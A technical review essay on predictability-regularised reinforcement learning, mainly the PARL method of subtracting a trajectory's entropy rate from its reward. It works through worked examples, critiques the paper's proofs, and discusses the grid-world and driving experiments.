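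In a grid world where the shortest path alternated between moving up and moving right, both new agents preferred this path. SAC took several different paths. An agent called MIRACLE, which learns how common each action is but not the order of actions, went straight up and then right. Saanum and colleagues use this result to show that rewarding simplicity one action at a time can miss a simple pattern spread over several steps.

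Both agents keep SAC's entropy bonus, the term −α log π(u | x) in their rewards. In SPAC, the whole penalty averages to the divergence from the policy to the transformer's prediction, so it is zero whenever the two give every action the same probability. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step receives no penalty if the transformer predicts 50/50. SPAC therefore penalises actions that depend on the state in ways that cannot be predicted from earlier actions. In LZ-SAC, coin tosses lengthen the compressed sequence, but the entropy bonus offsets part of the resulting penalty.

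### What the compression reward achieved

Saanum and colleagues trained the agents on eight simulated control tasks, with five runs per task and a million steps per run. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC and MIRACLE on most tasks, often reached a higher final return, and at worst matched SAC. The researchers tested whether LZ-SAC did better only because it acted less randomly, but reducing SAC's entropy bonus did not close the gap and often lowered SAC's returns.

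*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) later reported a different result. LZ-SAC, used as a baseline, scored below SAC on all six movement tasks, with 20 runs each.

SPAC did better than the other agents on two tasks, but on the hopper, cheetah and walker bodies it earned about 75% of LZ-SAC's return. It simplified its movements more drastically, sending some joints the same command throughout the episode and alternating between two extremes for others. It earned the most reward per bit of action entropy in five of the eight tasks, and LZ-SAC did so in the other three.

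That last measure has the same weakness as SMiRL's reward. The researchers pooled the actions from 50 episodes and calculated the entropy of the pool, which does not depend on the order of the actions. An agent that alternates between left and right therefore scores 1 bit, the same as one that chooses between them by coin toss.

The evidence on robustness is also mixed. When Saanum and colleagues added noise to the observations, LZ-SAC earned the highest average return at every noise level. But under noise it kept 28% of its noise-free return, compared with 30% for SAC and larger shares for SPAC and MIRACLE. LZ-SAC's lead under noise may therefore come mostly from its lead without noise.

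In another test, the agents chose their first 15 actions as usual. A sequence model then generated the rest of the episode from those actions alone, with no further observations. The transformer usually earned the most reward. On the cheetah and walker running tasks, choosing actions that LZ4 could encode compactly did nearly as well as the transformer and better than the action distributions assumed by SAC and MIRACLE. This shows that the start of a run contains useful information about how to continue it. The researchers measured reward but did not check whether the generated actions matched those the agent would have chosen.

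### Why none of these is the entropy rate

SMiRL measures how unfamiliar the agent's states are, RPC measures how many bits the agent takes from observations beyond those it predicted, and LZ-SAC measures how much each action lengthens a compressed record of the agent's actions. The entropy rate instead measures how uncertain the next state is to an observer who knows the present one.

Suppose a robot crosses a very wide hall with an uneven floor. At every step, the floor pushes it one cell to the left or right, each with probability 1/2. The robot can ignore the pushes, or it can steer back each time to undo the last one. If it steers back, only the newest push displaces it, so it is always one cell to the left or right of its intended line. The table applies each measure to the robot's sideways movement, assuming a perfect latent model and an ideal compressor, and leaving out LZ-SAC's entropy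 bonus.

| Method | What it counts | Drive straight on | Steer back |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMiRL | Entropy of visited positions (bits) | Grows without limit | 1 |
| RPC | Observation bits per step | 0 | 1 |
| LZ-SAC | Compressed length of actions (bits per step) | 0 | 1 |
| PARL | Entropy rate of positions (bits per step) | 1 | 1 |

SMiRL favours steering back because that keeps the robot near familiar positions. RPC and LZ-SAC favour driving straight on, because to steer back the robot has to observe which way the floor pushed it, and its steering commands are as random as the pushes. The entropy rate is the same either way, because an observer who knows where the robot is and how it steers still cannot predict the next push.

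A designer who wants the parcel robot to move predictably would want it to take the dry route A, which has an entropy rate of zero. Route B has a higher entropy rate because the robot slips on the ramp. If the same command brings the robot home from either landing, it does not need to observe which way it slipped, and its commands are the same on every trip. RPC and LZ-SAC then add no penalty for the slip, so they give the robot no lasting reason to avoid the ramp. SMiRL slightly favours the ramp, because the visited positions have a little less entropy on route B. Of the four measures, only the entropy rate gives the robot a reason to take route A.

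## Reward minus entropy rate: the objective and its theory

PARL gives the parcel robot a reason to avoid the slippery ramp by subtracting the entropy rate of its trajectory from its reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues posted the method in November 2023, revised it four times and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2025. They look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) − k h(π),

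where J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards, h(π) is the entropy rate and k is the trade-off weight, a positive number that the designer picks. The search covers stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend on the current state but not on the time. Jarne Ornia and colleagues chose a weighted sum so that agents could find efficient trade-offs, and note that other ways of handling two objectives would also work. They do not claim that every agent should be predictable, only that an agent should produce less information when it can still solve its task.

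### Why local entropy is not an ordinary reward

The entropy rate is the long-run average of the local entropy l(x), but subtracting k l(x) from the reward at every step is not enough, because l(x) depends on the agent's policy. For example, the route the parcel robot takes from its base fully determines its next position. The local entropy at the base is 0 if the robot always takes the same route, but 1 bit if it tosses a fair coin to choose between routes A and B.

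An ordinary reward assigns a number to each action in each state, and a policy that mixes two actions earns the average of their numbers. If both actions are worth 0, the average is 0, so an ordinary reward cannot reproduce the 1 bit of local entropy that comes from mixing them. Because local entropy depends on the whole set of action probabilities, the standard theory of average rewards does not cover it, and that theory's guarantee that some deterministic policy is optimal does not automatically apply.

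Jarne Ornia and colleagues replace local entropy with a quantity that the theory does cover, the surrogate entropy:

s(x, u) = −Σ P(y | x, u) log P(y | x, u), summed over the next states y.

This is the uncertainty about the next state given the current state and action. It is 0 bits for either action at the base and 1 bit on the ramp. Its long-run average under a policy π is the surrogate entropy rate, hₛ(π).

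### The surrogate never exceeds the true rate

The paper's first lemma states that hₛ(π) ≤ h(π) for every policy, with equality if the policy is deterministic. The proof rests on the shape of the function −p log p, which is concave: its value at an average is at least the average of its values. For any next state y, the probability p(y | x) is the average of P(y | x, u) over the actions that the policy might take. Therefore

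−p(y | x) log p(y | x) ≥ Σ π(u | x) [ −P(y | x, u) log P(y | x, u) ], summed over the actions u.

Adding this up over all next states gives

l(x) ≥ Σ π(u | x) s(x, u).

Over a long run, the left side averages to h(π) and the right side to hₛ(π). Both averages use the same weights, which are the shares of time the agent spends in each state under π. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so there is no averaging over actions and the two sides are equal.

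Suppose one command sends a robot left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, and another does the reverse. Each command has a surrogate entropy of 0.47 bits. A robot that picks between them with a fair coin toss goes left and right equally often, so its local entropy is 1 bit, and the surrogate understates it by 0.53 bits.

Theorem 1 uses the lemma to show that minimising the surrogate is enough. Because s(x, u) is an ordinary cost, the standard theory guarantees a deterministic policy π̂ with the lowest possible surrogate rate. For any other policy π,

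h(π̂) = hₛ(π̂) ≤ hₛ(π) ≤ h(π).

The equality holds because π̂ is deterministic, the first inequality because π̂ minimises the surrogate, and the second by the lemma. So π̂ also has the lowest true entropy rate, and the agent can search for π̂ without computing a local entropy. By the same argument, restricted to nearby policies, a deterministic local minimum of the surrogate rate is also a local minimum of the true rate.

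The theorem does not cover a randomised policy that minimises the surrogate, because the surrogate leaves out some of the policy's unpredictability. For the same reason, maximising the surrogate may not make a guard robot as unpredictable as possible. In the two-route example, the surrogate rate is highest when the robot always crosses the ramp, but maximising the true rate requires the robot to randomise its route as well.

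### What the surrogate leaves out

The gap between the two quantities has a simple meaning, although Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not give it. The local entropy is the uncertainty about the next state Y before an observer knows the action U. The average surrogate entropy is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows it. The difference is by definition the mutual information between the action and the next state:

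l(x) − Σ π(u | x) s(x, u) = I(U; Y | x).

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the next state reveals about the agent's action. The surrogate therefore omits the randomness in the agent's choice that shows in its movement. The omitted amount is zero if the choice does not affect the next state, as with the arm that pushes a door open. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between two corridors, the surrogate omits one full bit, because the next position completely reveals the result of the toss.

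Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a closely related split of the next state's entropy. For each action, they separate the environment's own noise, s(x, u), from the Kullback-Leibler divergence between P(y | x, u) and p(y | x). That divergence is small when the action leads to much the same states as the policy does on average. Its average over the policy's actions equals the mutual information.

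Baram and colleagues wanted agents to explore, so they rewarded the divergence and dropped the noise, which they considered undesirable for control and hard to estimate. PARL instead penalises the noise and drops the divergence. Baram and colleagues also show how to estimate the divergence without predicting the next state. They train a network to predict which action u led from state x to state y, then compare its probability q(u | x, y) with the policy's probability π(u | x), using log( q(u | x, y) / π(u | x) ). A designer could use the same estimate to measure how much visible randomness PARL's penalty misses.

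The omission can be large. In a finite-state world with deterministic transitions, the surrogate rate is zero for every policy. A robot that moves uniformly at random to one of four neighbouring cells on a deterministic grid has a true entropy rate of 2 bits per step but receives no penalty. A language model that only writes text also receives no penalty, however much its answers vary, because its transitions are deterministic too.

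Jarne Ornia and colleagues see an advantage here, because the penalty steers agents towards less uncertain parts of the environment without directly discouraging exploration. That is a good reason to use the surrogate during training, when random choices help the agent learn. But the surrogate does not itself remove those choices. A policy may become deterministic because one action earns more than the others, or an operator may switch sampling off. In a deterministic environment, the surrogate penalty does not counteract any entropy bonus the designer has added.

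### The weight at which the two routes tie

The trade-off for the parcel robot is easiest to see first with average reward, because reward and entropy are then both amounts per step. Route A scores 0.25 for any k, because its entropy rate is zero. Route B has a reward of 1/3 and an entropy of 1/3 bit per step, so it scores (1 − k)/3. The scores are equal at k = 0.25 per bit, or about 0.36 per nat. The robot should cross the ramp if k is below this value and go round if k is above it.

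If the robot takes route B with probability q each time it leaves the base, a round trip lasts 4 − q steps on average and includes q slips. Its score under the surrogate is then

(1 − kq) / (4 − q).

At k = 0.25 this equals 0.25 for every q. The surrogate objective is therefore indifferent between the two routes and any mixture of them. The true objective also counts the uncertainty from the choice of route, so it ranks the mixtures lower:

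| Policy at k = 0.25 | Reward per step | Surrogate rate (bits) | True rate (bits) | Surrogate score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always route A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always route B | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fair coin | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.429 | 0.25 | 0.179 |

The coin's two entropy rates differ by 0.286 bits per step because the robot reaches the base once every 3.5 steps on average and reveals one bit about its choice each time.

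At any other k, one of the pure routes has the highest surrogate score, but the difference is small near the tie. At k = 0.24, route B scores 0.253 and the coin 0.251. Under the true objective, which is what the designer cares about, the coin scores only 0.183. An agent that stopped training while still tossing the coin would appear almost optimal under the surrogate but be far from optimal under the true objective.

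### Adding the reward back

Theorem 1 is about minimising entropy alone, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues are careful to say so. Its argument extends to the combined objective in one line. Suppose that a deterministic policy π̂ has the highest surrogate score, J − k hₛ, of all policies. Then for any policy π,

J(π̂) − k h(π̂) = J(π̂) − k hₛ(π̂) ≥ J(π) − k hₛ(π) ≥ J(π) − k h(π),

so π̂ also has the highest true score. The argument works for discounted and average reward alike, provided that a deterministic policy with the highest surrogate score exists.

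With average reward, some stationary deterministic policy always maximises the surrogate objective. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) proves, for a more general class of models, that a weighted sum of long-run averages equals the long-run average of the weighted sum. Maximising the surrogate objective is therefore an ordinary average-reward problem in which the agent earns r(x, u) − k s(x, u) at each step. *On reachability of Markov chains* (2018) gives the standard result that a stationary deterministic policy attains the best average reward in such a problem. This result doesn't require every state to be reachable from every other, so it covers the two pure routes.

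An agent may still end up with a randomised policy that ties for the highest surrogate score, like the coin at k = 0.25. Under the assumptions of PARL's theory, the agent's operator can make the policy deterministic by picking any one of the actions it uses in each state and having the agent always take that action there. The surrogate score stays the same, and the resulting policy also has the highest true score.

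### Discounted reward and a long-run penalty

PARL as published combines a discounted sum of rewards with a long-run average entropy rate, and for this combination a deterministic policy need not be best. The parcel robot is an example. With γ = 0.9 and a start at the base, the discounted rewards of the two routes are 2.120 and 2.989, so the routes tie at k = 2.607 per bit. This is about ten times the earlier figure because a discounted sum with γ = 0.9 adds up roughly ten steps of reward.

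| Policy at γ = 0.9, k = 2.607 | Discounted reward | Surrogate score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always route A | 2.120 | 2.120 | 2.120 |
| Always route B | 2.989 | 2.120 | 2.120 |
| Fair coin | 2.503 | 2.130 | 1.385 |

The coin now has a higher surrogate score than either pure route. It earns 44% of route B's extra discounted reward with only 43% of route B's surrogate entropy rate, because discounting gives extra weight to the first trips from the base. Under the true objective, it is by far the worst of the three. For any k between 2.48 and 2.74, some randomised policy beats both pure routes on the surrogate score, so minimising the surrogate penalty can lead the agent to randomise when the true objective would not.

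The pure routes break the paper's assumptions about the Markov chain, but the example does not depend on this. If each command at the base had a small enough chance of sending the robot down the wrong route, every policy would meet those assumptions and the ranking would stay the same.

The lemma still guarantees that a policy with the highest surrogate score falls short of the best true score by at most k times the gap between the two entropy rates for that policy. In this example, the best surrogate policy takes route B about 57% of the time and loses 0.74, just under the limit of 0.75. The range of k where this problem occurs also shrinks as the agent looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99, it is only 25.00 to 25.25.

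Researchers in operations research studied such combinations decades before PARL. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz trace them to 1982, when Golabi, Kulkarni and Way combined a discounted and an average criterion to manage a state's road surfaces. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* shows that randomised stationary policies can outperform deterministic ones, that policies that change over time can do better still, and that an optimal policy might not exist.

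The parcel robot example shows that an optimum may not exist. Suppose the robot takes route B for its first 20 trips and route A after that. Its discounted reward is 2.987, almost as high as for always taking route B, because rewards after 60 steps are so heavily discounted. Its entropy rate is zero, because a finite number of early steps doesn't affect an average over an infinite run. Switching after 30 trips would score slightly higher, and switching after 40 higher still. As the switch moves later, the score approaches 2.989 but never reaches it, because a robot that never switches keeps slipping, and the resulting positive entropy rate lowers its score.

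Near-optimal policies typically have this form. Feinberg and Shwartz describe a result by Fernandez-Gaucherand, Ghosh and Marcus in which a deterministic policy comes within any chosen margin of the best score and, after some fixed time, coincides with the policy that is best for the average alone. In *Weighted Markov Decision Processes with Perturbation*, Liu and Filar prove that near-optimal policies that eventually become deterministic and stationary still exist when the model is slightly perturbed.

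A robot that followed such a policy would be unpredictable while its reward mattered and predictable only afterwards, which would be of little use to people who interact with it early on. Jarne Ornia and colleagues rule out this behaviour by considering only stationary policies. Under their assumptions, a best stationary policy exists because the reward and the entropy rate both vary continuously with the action probabilities, but it may have to randomise. The restriction also depends on what the policy can observe, since a network that received the time as an input could learn to switch from unpredictable to predictable behaviour.

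One way around the problem is to replace the entropy rate with a discounted sum. Feinberg and Shwartz point out that optimal policies exist for mixtures of discounted sums if the numbers of states and actions are finite. However, *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that when the discount factors differ, there may be no near-optimal stationary policy. Using the same factor for the reward and the surrogate entropy avoids this. The agent then faces an ordinary discounted problem with reward r(x, u) − k s(x, u), which always has a deterministic stationary solution, and the one-line argument above still works with discounted sums in place of averages. The drawback is that entropy far in the future counts less than entropy now.

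### What an imperfect model does to the penalty

The agent does not know P(y | x, u), so it has to compute the surrogate from a learned dynamics model. The paper's Proposition 1 limits the resulting error. If the total variation distance between the learned and the true distribution over next states is at most ε for every state and action, then the proposition states that the surrogate entropy is wrong by at most

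K(ε) = ε log |X| − ε log ε,

where |X| is the number of states. With 100 states and ε = 0.01, each term is 0.046 nats, so K is about 0.092 nats, or 0.13 bits.

The same limit applies to the entropy rate of any policy. The agent visits states in the real environment and uses the model only to calculate the surrogate entropy at each one. Because the error at each step is at most K, the average error over a long run is also at most K, and the combined score is off by at most k times K.

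The constant in this bound is slightly too small under the usual definition of total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Jarne Ornia and colleagues derive the bound from the Fannes–Audenaert inequality, which limits how far the entropies of two distributions can differ. The version they quote contains twice the total variation, but they replace this with ε instead of 2ε.

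The error can exceed the proposition's limit. Suppose that an action always leads to the same one of 100 states, but the model gives that state a probability of only 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over the remaining 99. The total variation distance is 0.01, and the model's entropy is 0.102 nats, while the true entropy is zero. Using 2ε in the formula raises the limit to 0.170 nats, which does hold. With this correction, the error still vanishes as the model improves, which is the proposition's main point.

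Errors of this size can change which route the robot prefers. The two-route world has seven positions. Suppose the model is exact on route B but, at every step of route A, moves 1% of the probability from the true next position to the other six, split evenly. It assigns route A an entropy rate of 0.107 bits instead of zero. At k = 0.3, the true scores are 0.25 for route A and 0.233 for route B. With the model's error, route A appears to score 0.218, so the robot chooses route B, the slippery ramp. Nearly certain transitions are the most sensitive to such errors, because entropy rises steeply when the model gives an impossible outcome even a small probability.

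### How far the convergence proofs go

An agent's current action also affects later entropy. PARL accounts for this with an entropy value function W(x), the expected total by which the surrogate entropy exceeds its long-run average when the agent starts from x. W does for the entropy penalty what an ordinary value function does for reward. On route B, the ramp has a higher entropy value than the landings because a slip is about to happen. A critic estimates W, or the corresponding value S(x, u) of each action, from experience.

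Proposition 2 states that the critic ends up close to the best available approximation of the true values, and that the remaining distance goes to zero as the model error ε does. It assumes that the critic's output is linear in its parameters, which is not true of neural networks. The proof also has two gaps.

It treats the error in the entropy values as no larger than the single-step error K(ε), but a value is a sum over many steps, so small errors can accumulate. Suppose an agent moves between two states, with a 1% chance of switching at each step. If the model overstates the surrogate entropy by 0.01 nats in one state and understates it by 0.01 nats in the other, the average is right, but each state's value is wrong by 0.5 nats, fifty times the error per step. The correct bound on the error in the values multiplies K(ε) by a number that depends on how quickly the agent moves between different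 parts of its environment.

The proof also describes K(ε) as O(ε), meaning that it shrinks at least in proportion to ε. It does not, because

K(ε)/ε = log |X| − log ε,

which grows without limit as ε falls to zero. With 100 states, the ratio is 9.2 at ε = 0.01 and 18.4 at ε = 0.000001. The right order is ε log(1/ε), so the error shrinks slightly more slowly than the model's own. Neither gap overturns the proposition. For a fixed policy and a finite environment the extra multiplier is a finite number, and K(ε) still goes to zero, which is all that the rest of the argument needs. A designer who wanted to know how accurate the model has to be would, however, get far too optimistic an answer from the printed steps.

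Theorem 2 states that PARL's policy updates converge to a local maximum of the combined surrogate objective, as calculated with the learned model. At each update, PARL estimates the gradient of the discounted reward, subtracts k times the gradient of the surrogate entropy rate, and moves the policy's parameters in the resulting direction. The theorem's main step is sound. The gradient of a weighted difference is the weighted difference of the gradients, so each update follows the gradient of the combined objective, apart from noise and estimation errors.

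The final step is unsound. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that both objectives must be locally concave because gradient methods can find their local maxima, and that the combination of the two is therefore locally concave too. The parcel robot is a counterexample to the premise. As the probability of route B rises from 0 to 1/2 to 1, the discounted reward rises from 2.120 to 2.503 to 2.989. The middle value is below the average of the other two, 2.554, and the whole curve is convex, yet gradient ascent climbs it until the probability reaches 1. Even if each objective were concave around its own maximum, the two maxima would usually belong to different policies, and neither objective need be concave near a compromise between them.

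A weaker form of the theorem holds without concavity. If the objective is smooth, the step sizes are suitable and the gradients are accurate, standard results show that gradient ascent converges to a point where the gradient is zero or where the limits on the parameters prevent further ascent. Such a point is often a local maximum, but it can also be a saddle point or lie on a flat stretch. In the two-route example with average reward and k = 0.25, the surrogate objective is the same whatever the probability of taking each route, so an agent that started by choosing with a fair coin would keep doing so.

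The distinction affects what guarantees an observer has about the trained agent. If training ends at a deterministic local maximum of the surrogate objective, then by the lemma that policy is also a local maximum of the true objective. If training ends at a randomised one, a nearby policy may do better on the true objective, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues note for the pure entropy problem.

### Folding the penalty into the reward

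For designers who are willing to average the task reward as well, the paper offers a simpler version. The surrogate entropy is the average of −log P(y | x, u) over the possible next states, so the agent can pay for the surprise of the transition that actually happens instead of for the average surprise. Its reward for moving from x to y after action u becomes

R(x, u, y) + k log P(y | x, u).

On the parcel robot's routes, every step with a certain outcome keeps its original reward because log 1 = 0. The robot slips on the ramp with probability 1/2, which reduces the reward by k per trip when k is in reward per bit. A round trip on route B therefore earns 1 − k over three steps, as before.

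This version needs one value function instead of two, and the agent calculates only the probability that the model gave to the state that followed, not the entropy of the model's whole forecast. The formula resembles SMiRL's reward, log p(x), but it takes the previous state and action into account, so an agent that moves through many rooms in a regular pattern is not penalised.

The individual rewards are noisier, however. If the robot slipped left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, the penalty would be 0.15k on most crossings and 3.32k on the occasional slip to the right. The average is 0.47k, the same as the surrogate's penalty on every crossing, but the agent needs more crossings to learn it. The penalty for a very rare event also depends on the model's estimate of a very small probability, which is hard to get right.

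A small change would make the penalty cover the agent's own visible randomness as well, although the paper does not propose it. The designer could train a second model to predict the next state from the current state alone, without the action, and use its probability p(y | x) in the reward:

R(x, u, y) + k log p(y | x).

On average, this reward equals the task reward minus k times the true entropy rate. Jarne Ornia and colleagues introduced the surrogate because the forecast p(y | x) changes whenever the policy does. For a policy-gradient method, this is a smaller problem than it seems. A small change in the policy alters the forecast probabilities, but they still add up to 1, so the changes in log p(y | x) average to zero. The agent can therefore treat the current forecast as fixed when it calculates each update and still get the correct gradient, as long as the forecast is accurate and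 the data come from the current policy.

This reward penalises a robot for tossing a coin at its base. The designer loses the guarantee that comes with a fixed reward, because the forecast has to change with the agent throughout training. Methods that learn from old data would also have to recompute the reward for every stored transition. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use both the surrogate and a discounted task reward in their algorithms, so their agents learn two value functions alongside the dynamics model.

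## Training the predictable agent and what the experiments found

To train a PARL agent, Jarne Ornia and colleagues add three parts to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm: a network that forecasts the next state, an estimate of entropy based on its forecast errors, and a second value function for future entropy. They tested the agents on two small grid worlds, two driving tasks and several simulated walking bodies, with no human participants. A small entropy penalty often made the agents' next states easier to forecast with little loss of reward, while a large one could cut reward by more than half. However, the walking simulator contains no randomness, so its scores cannot measure how much randomness the agents avoided.

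### One round of training

Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy for T steps and stores each state, action and next state in a buffer.
2. It trains the dynamics model on the buffer, which also holds older transitions, so that the model does not depend too heavily on the latest policy.
3. It uses the model to estimate the surrogate entropy s(x, u) at each step of the new trajectory, and takes the average as its estimate of the entropy rate.
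4. It updates the policy along the combined gradient, which is the reward gradient minus k times the entropy gradient.
5. It updates the critics for reward and entropy.

The model trains on transitions from a randomly initialised policy before the agent starts learning. A delay setting also lets the agent improve its reward for a while before the entropy penalty begins.

PAPPO is the version of PARL built on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. For a move from x to y after action u, PAPPO calculates an entropy advantage

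A = s(x, u) − h + W(y) − W(x),

where h is the estimated surrogate entropy rate and W is the entropy value function. A positive value means that the action leads to more entropy than the policy usually produces from that state.

Suppose the parcel robot tosses a fair coin at its base to choose between the dry route A and the slippery route B. Its surrogate rate is 1/7 bit per step. The step onto route B is certain, so s = 0, but the ramp's entropy value is 5/7 higher than the base's because the robot may slip there. The entropy advantage of route B is therefore 0 − 1/7 + 5/7, or 4/7. The same calculation with average reward gives route B a reward advantage of 1/7 because it is shorter. The combined advantage is (1 − 4k)/7, so training makes route B more likely if k is below 0.25 and less likely if k is above 0.25, the weight at which the two routes tied in the theory.

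PASAC is built on SAC and learns from stored transitions. It trains a second action-value function, S(x, u), for future surrogate entropy, and its actor maximises the average of

Q(x, u) − k S(x, u) − α log π(u | x).

The derivation of SAC's best policy still applies with Q − kS in place of Q, so each action's probability is proportional to exp((Q − kS)/α). PASAC therefore keeps the bonus for random actions while penalising noise in the environment. If two actions have equal reward values but their entropy values differ by 1, the agent picks the one with the lower entropy value 99.3% of the time at k = 0.5 and α = 0.1. If their entropy values are also equal, it picks each half the time, however large k is.

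### Estimating entropy from forecast errors

With continuous states, such as the angles and velocities of a robot's joints, the agent would need to know the probability density of every possible next state to calculate entropy exactly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the next state follows a normal distribution. Their network f(x, u) predicts only the mean, and they estimate entropy from how far the true next state y falls from the prediction:

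s(x, u) ≈ log E[ (f(x, u) − y)² ].

This is easy to compute, but it differs from the entropy of the transition in several ways. The simplest is a slip in the formula. A normal distribution in one dimension with variance σ² has an entropy of

½ log σ² + ½ (log 2π + 1) nats,

but the paper prints log σ² without the factor of ½. For a single coordinate, this doubles every difference in entropy, which has the same effect on training as doubling k. It does not change which of two policies has the lower entropy, but a reader who takes the published differences as nats will overstate them.

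The squared error also mixes two causes of surprise. If m is the true mean of the next state, then

E[ (f − y)² ] = σ² + (f − m)².

The first term is the randomness of the environment and the second is the model's error. If the variance is 0.01 and the model's forecast is off by 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.10, ten times the true variance. The agent cannot distinguish the two causes, so it avoids both random situations and those its model predicts badly.

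The normal distribution fits some kinds of randomness poorly. When the parcel robot slips to the left or right landing, the best forecast of the mean is the point halfway between them, where the robot never ends up. A slip of one metre to either side gives a variance of 1 and an estimate of 0, while a slip of one centimetre gives a variance of 0.0001 and an estimate of −9.2. The discrete entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so the estimate and the entropy in PARL's theory are different quantities. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the normality assumption strong and note that a designer can replace it with another model.

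### Training on variance instead of its logarithm

In practice, the researchers penalised the variance itself instead of its logarithm. When a transition is nearly certain, its variance is close to zero and the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which made training unstable. They reasoned that the variance could replace the logarithm because the two always rise and fall together.

Lower variance means lower entropy for a single transition, but this does not always hold for averages over many transitions. Suppose one agent alternates between steps with variances of 0.01 and 1, and another has a variance of 0.3 at every step. The first has the higher average variance (0.505 against 0.3) but the lower average log variance (−2.30 against −1.20). A penalty on variance therefore favours the second agent, even though the first has the lower entropy rate. The experiments apparently trained agents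 on variance but scored them on entropy, because some of the reported entropy rates are negative and a variance cannot be.

Penalising variance is still a reasonable way to make an agent predictable, because it lowers the average squared error of a forecast. The argument for using a surrogate also applies to variance, although the paper does not say so. For an observer who does not see the action, the variance of the next state is the average variance given the action, plus the variance caused by the agent's choice of action. The first term is the surrogate, so it is never larger than the true variance, and the two are equal for a deterministic policy. The same proof then shows that a deterministic policy that minimises the surrogate variance also minimises the true variance.

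The switch makes k harder to interpret. If a designer measures positions in centimetres instead of metres, the variance grows 10,000-fold, and k has to shrink by the same factor to keep the trade-off unchanged. With the logarithm, the change of units would add the same constant to every policy's score, which wouldn't affect the trade-off.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend tuning in three stages. A designer first finds good settings for the ordinary algorithm, then tunes the dynamics model with the predictability penalty switched off, and finally keeps both fixed while adjusting k until the agent behaves as desired. The last stage depends on the designer's judgement, because the method doesn't specify how much reward to give up for predictability. Their released code takes k as an input, along with the task, number of training steps and random seed, so a designer can easily train agents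 at several values of k and compare them.

### A switch and a slippery floor

The two grid worlds come closest to the situation the theory describes, because they contain randomness that the agent can avoid. In both, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for colliding or falling into lava.

In the first world, obstacles move about between the agent and the goal. The agent can stop them with a switch near its starting point, but it then earns 0.95 instead of 1. An ordinary agent has little reason to use the switch if it can dodge the obstacles. Jarne Ornia and colleagues report that PAPPO agents consistently used the switch and then moved freely to the goal. If we ignore discounting, an agent with k = 0.1 gains from giving up 0.05 of reward whenever the switch lowers its entropy rate by more than 0.5.

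The second world resembles the parcel robot's choice of routes. Much of the floor is slippery, and an agent that enters this region has a 0.35 probability of spinning to face a random direction. A path around the region is completely reliable. PPO agents crossed the slippery floor, while PAPPO agents went around it, following the same trajectory on every run.

The paper presents these results mainly as training curves and trajectory plots, so the size of the effect is hard to state. But its direction is clear and matches what the surrogate penalty should do.

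The switch also shows a side effect of measuring entropy over the whole state. The state includes the obstacles' positions, so the agent is penalised for their unpredictability as well as its own. Here it can reduce that penalty by stopping them. If the obstacles were people or other robots, the same penalty would give the agent a reason to block them, keep away from them or restrict what they do. A designer who wanted only the agent to be predictable could calculate the penalty from the agent's position alone, although its reactions to others would still make its movement uncertain.

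### Driving among other cars

For the driving tests, Jarne Ornia and colleagues used a simulator in which a car earns reward for keeping to a desired speed and loses reward for collisions. They compared the PPO version of PARL with ordinary PPO and with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each available action and picks the best. The table gives the averages and spreads for a busy highway.

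| Highway | Reward | Episode length | Speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 17.51 ± 7.73 | 20.92 ± 9.08 | 6.51 ± 0.34 | −0.37 ± 0.16 |
| PPO | 18.88 ± 6.74 | 24.41 ± 8.49 | 5.62 ± 0.10 | −0.88 ± 0.05 |
| PARL, k = 0.1 | 21.05 ± 4.03 | 28.56 ± 5.27 | 5.11 ± 0.05 | −1.43 ± 0.09 |
| PARL, k = 0.5 | 21.03 ± 2.05 | 29.60 ± 2.64 | 5.06 ± 0.01 | −1.51 ± 0.09 |
| PARL, k = 1 | 20.89 ± 2.05 | 29.61 ± 2.58 | 5.05 ± 0.00 | −1.51 ± 0.06 |

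With the penalty, the cars slowed down and stopped overtaking. They earned less per step than the PPO cars (0.71 at k = 0.5, compared with 0.77), but their episodes lasted longer, so their total reward was higher. Because a crash cuts an episode short, longer episodes suggest fewer crashes. If the entropy rates follow the printed formula, the fall from −0.88 to −1.51 means the typical squared forecast error dropped by nearly half.

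The smallest penalty produced most of the change, and raising k from 0.1 to 1 made little further difference. On the highway, predictability and reward did not conflict, because driving slowly in one lane improved both. PPO may have settled on a poor policy that any penalty on risky driving would have improved.

The roundabout produced the opposite behaviour:

| Roundabout | Reward | Episode length | Speed | Entropy rate |
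|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 22.53 ± 11.93 | 26.92 ± 14.41 | 3.09 ± 0.47 | −0.55 ± 0.88 |
| PPO | 29.26 ± 10.68 | 32.92 ± 11.67 | 2.80 ± 0.12 | −0.23 ± 0.27 |
| PARL, k = 0.1 | 28.86 ± 10.96 | 32.98 ± 12.23 | 2.65 ± 0.50 | −0.28 ± 0.77 |
| PARL, k = 0.5 | 17.99 ± 13.34 | 23.45 ± 17.60 | 3.75 ± 0.05 | −2.13 ± 0.12 |
| PARL, k = 1 | 16.83 ± 13.28 | 22.05 ± 17.67 | 3.79 ± 0.04 | −2.21 ± 0.14 |

At k = 0.1, the penalty had almost no effect on reward or entropy. At k = 0.5, reward fell by 39% and the cars drove a third faster than with PPO. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the roundabout is the main source of uncertainty, so the cars drove through it at a constant high speed.

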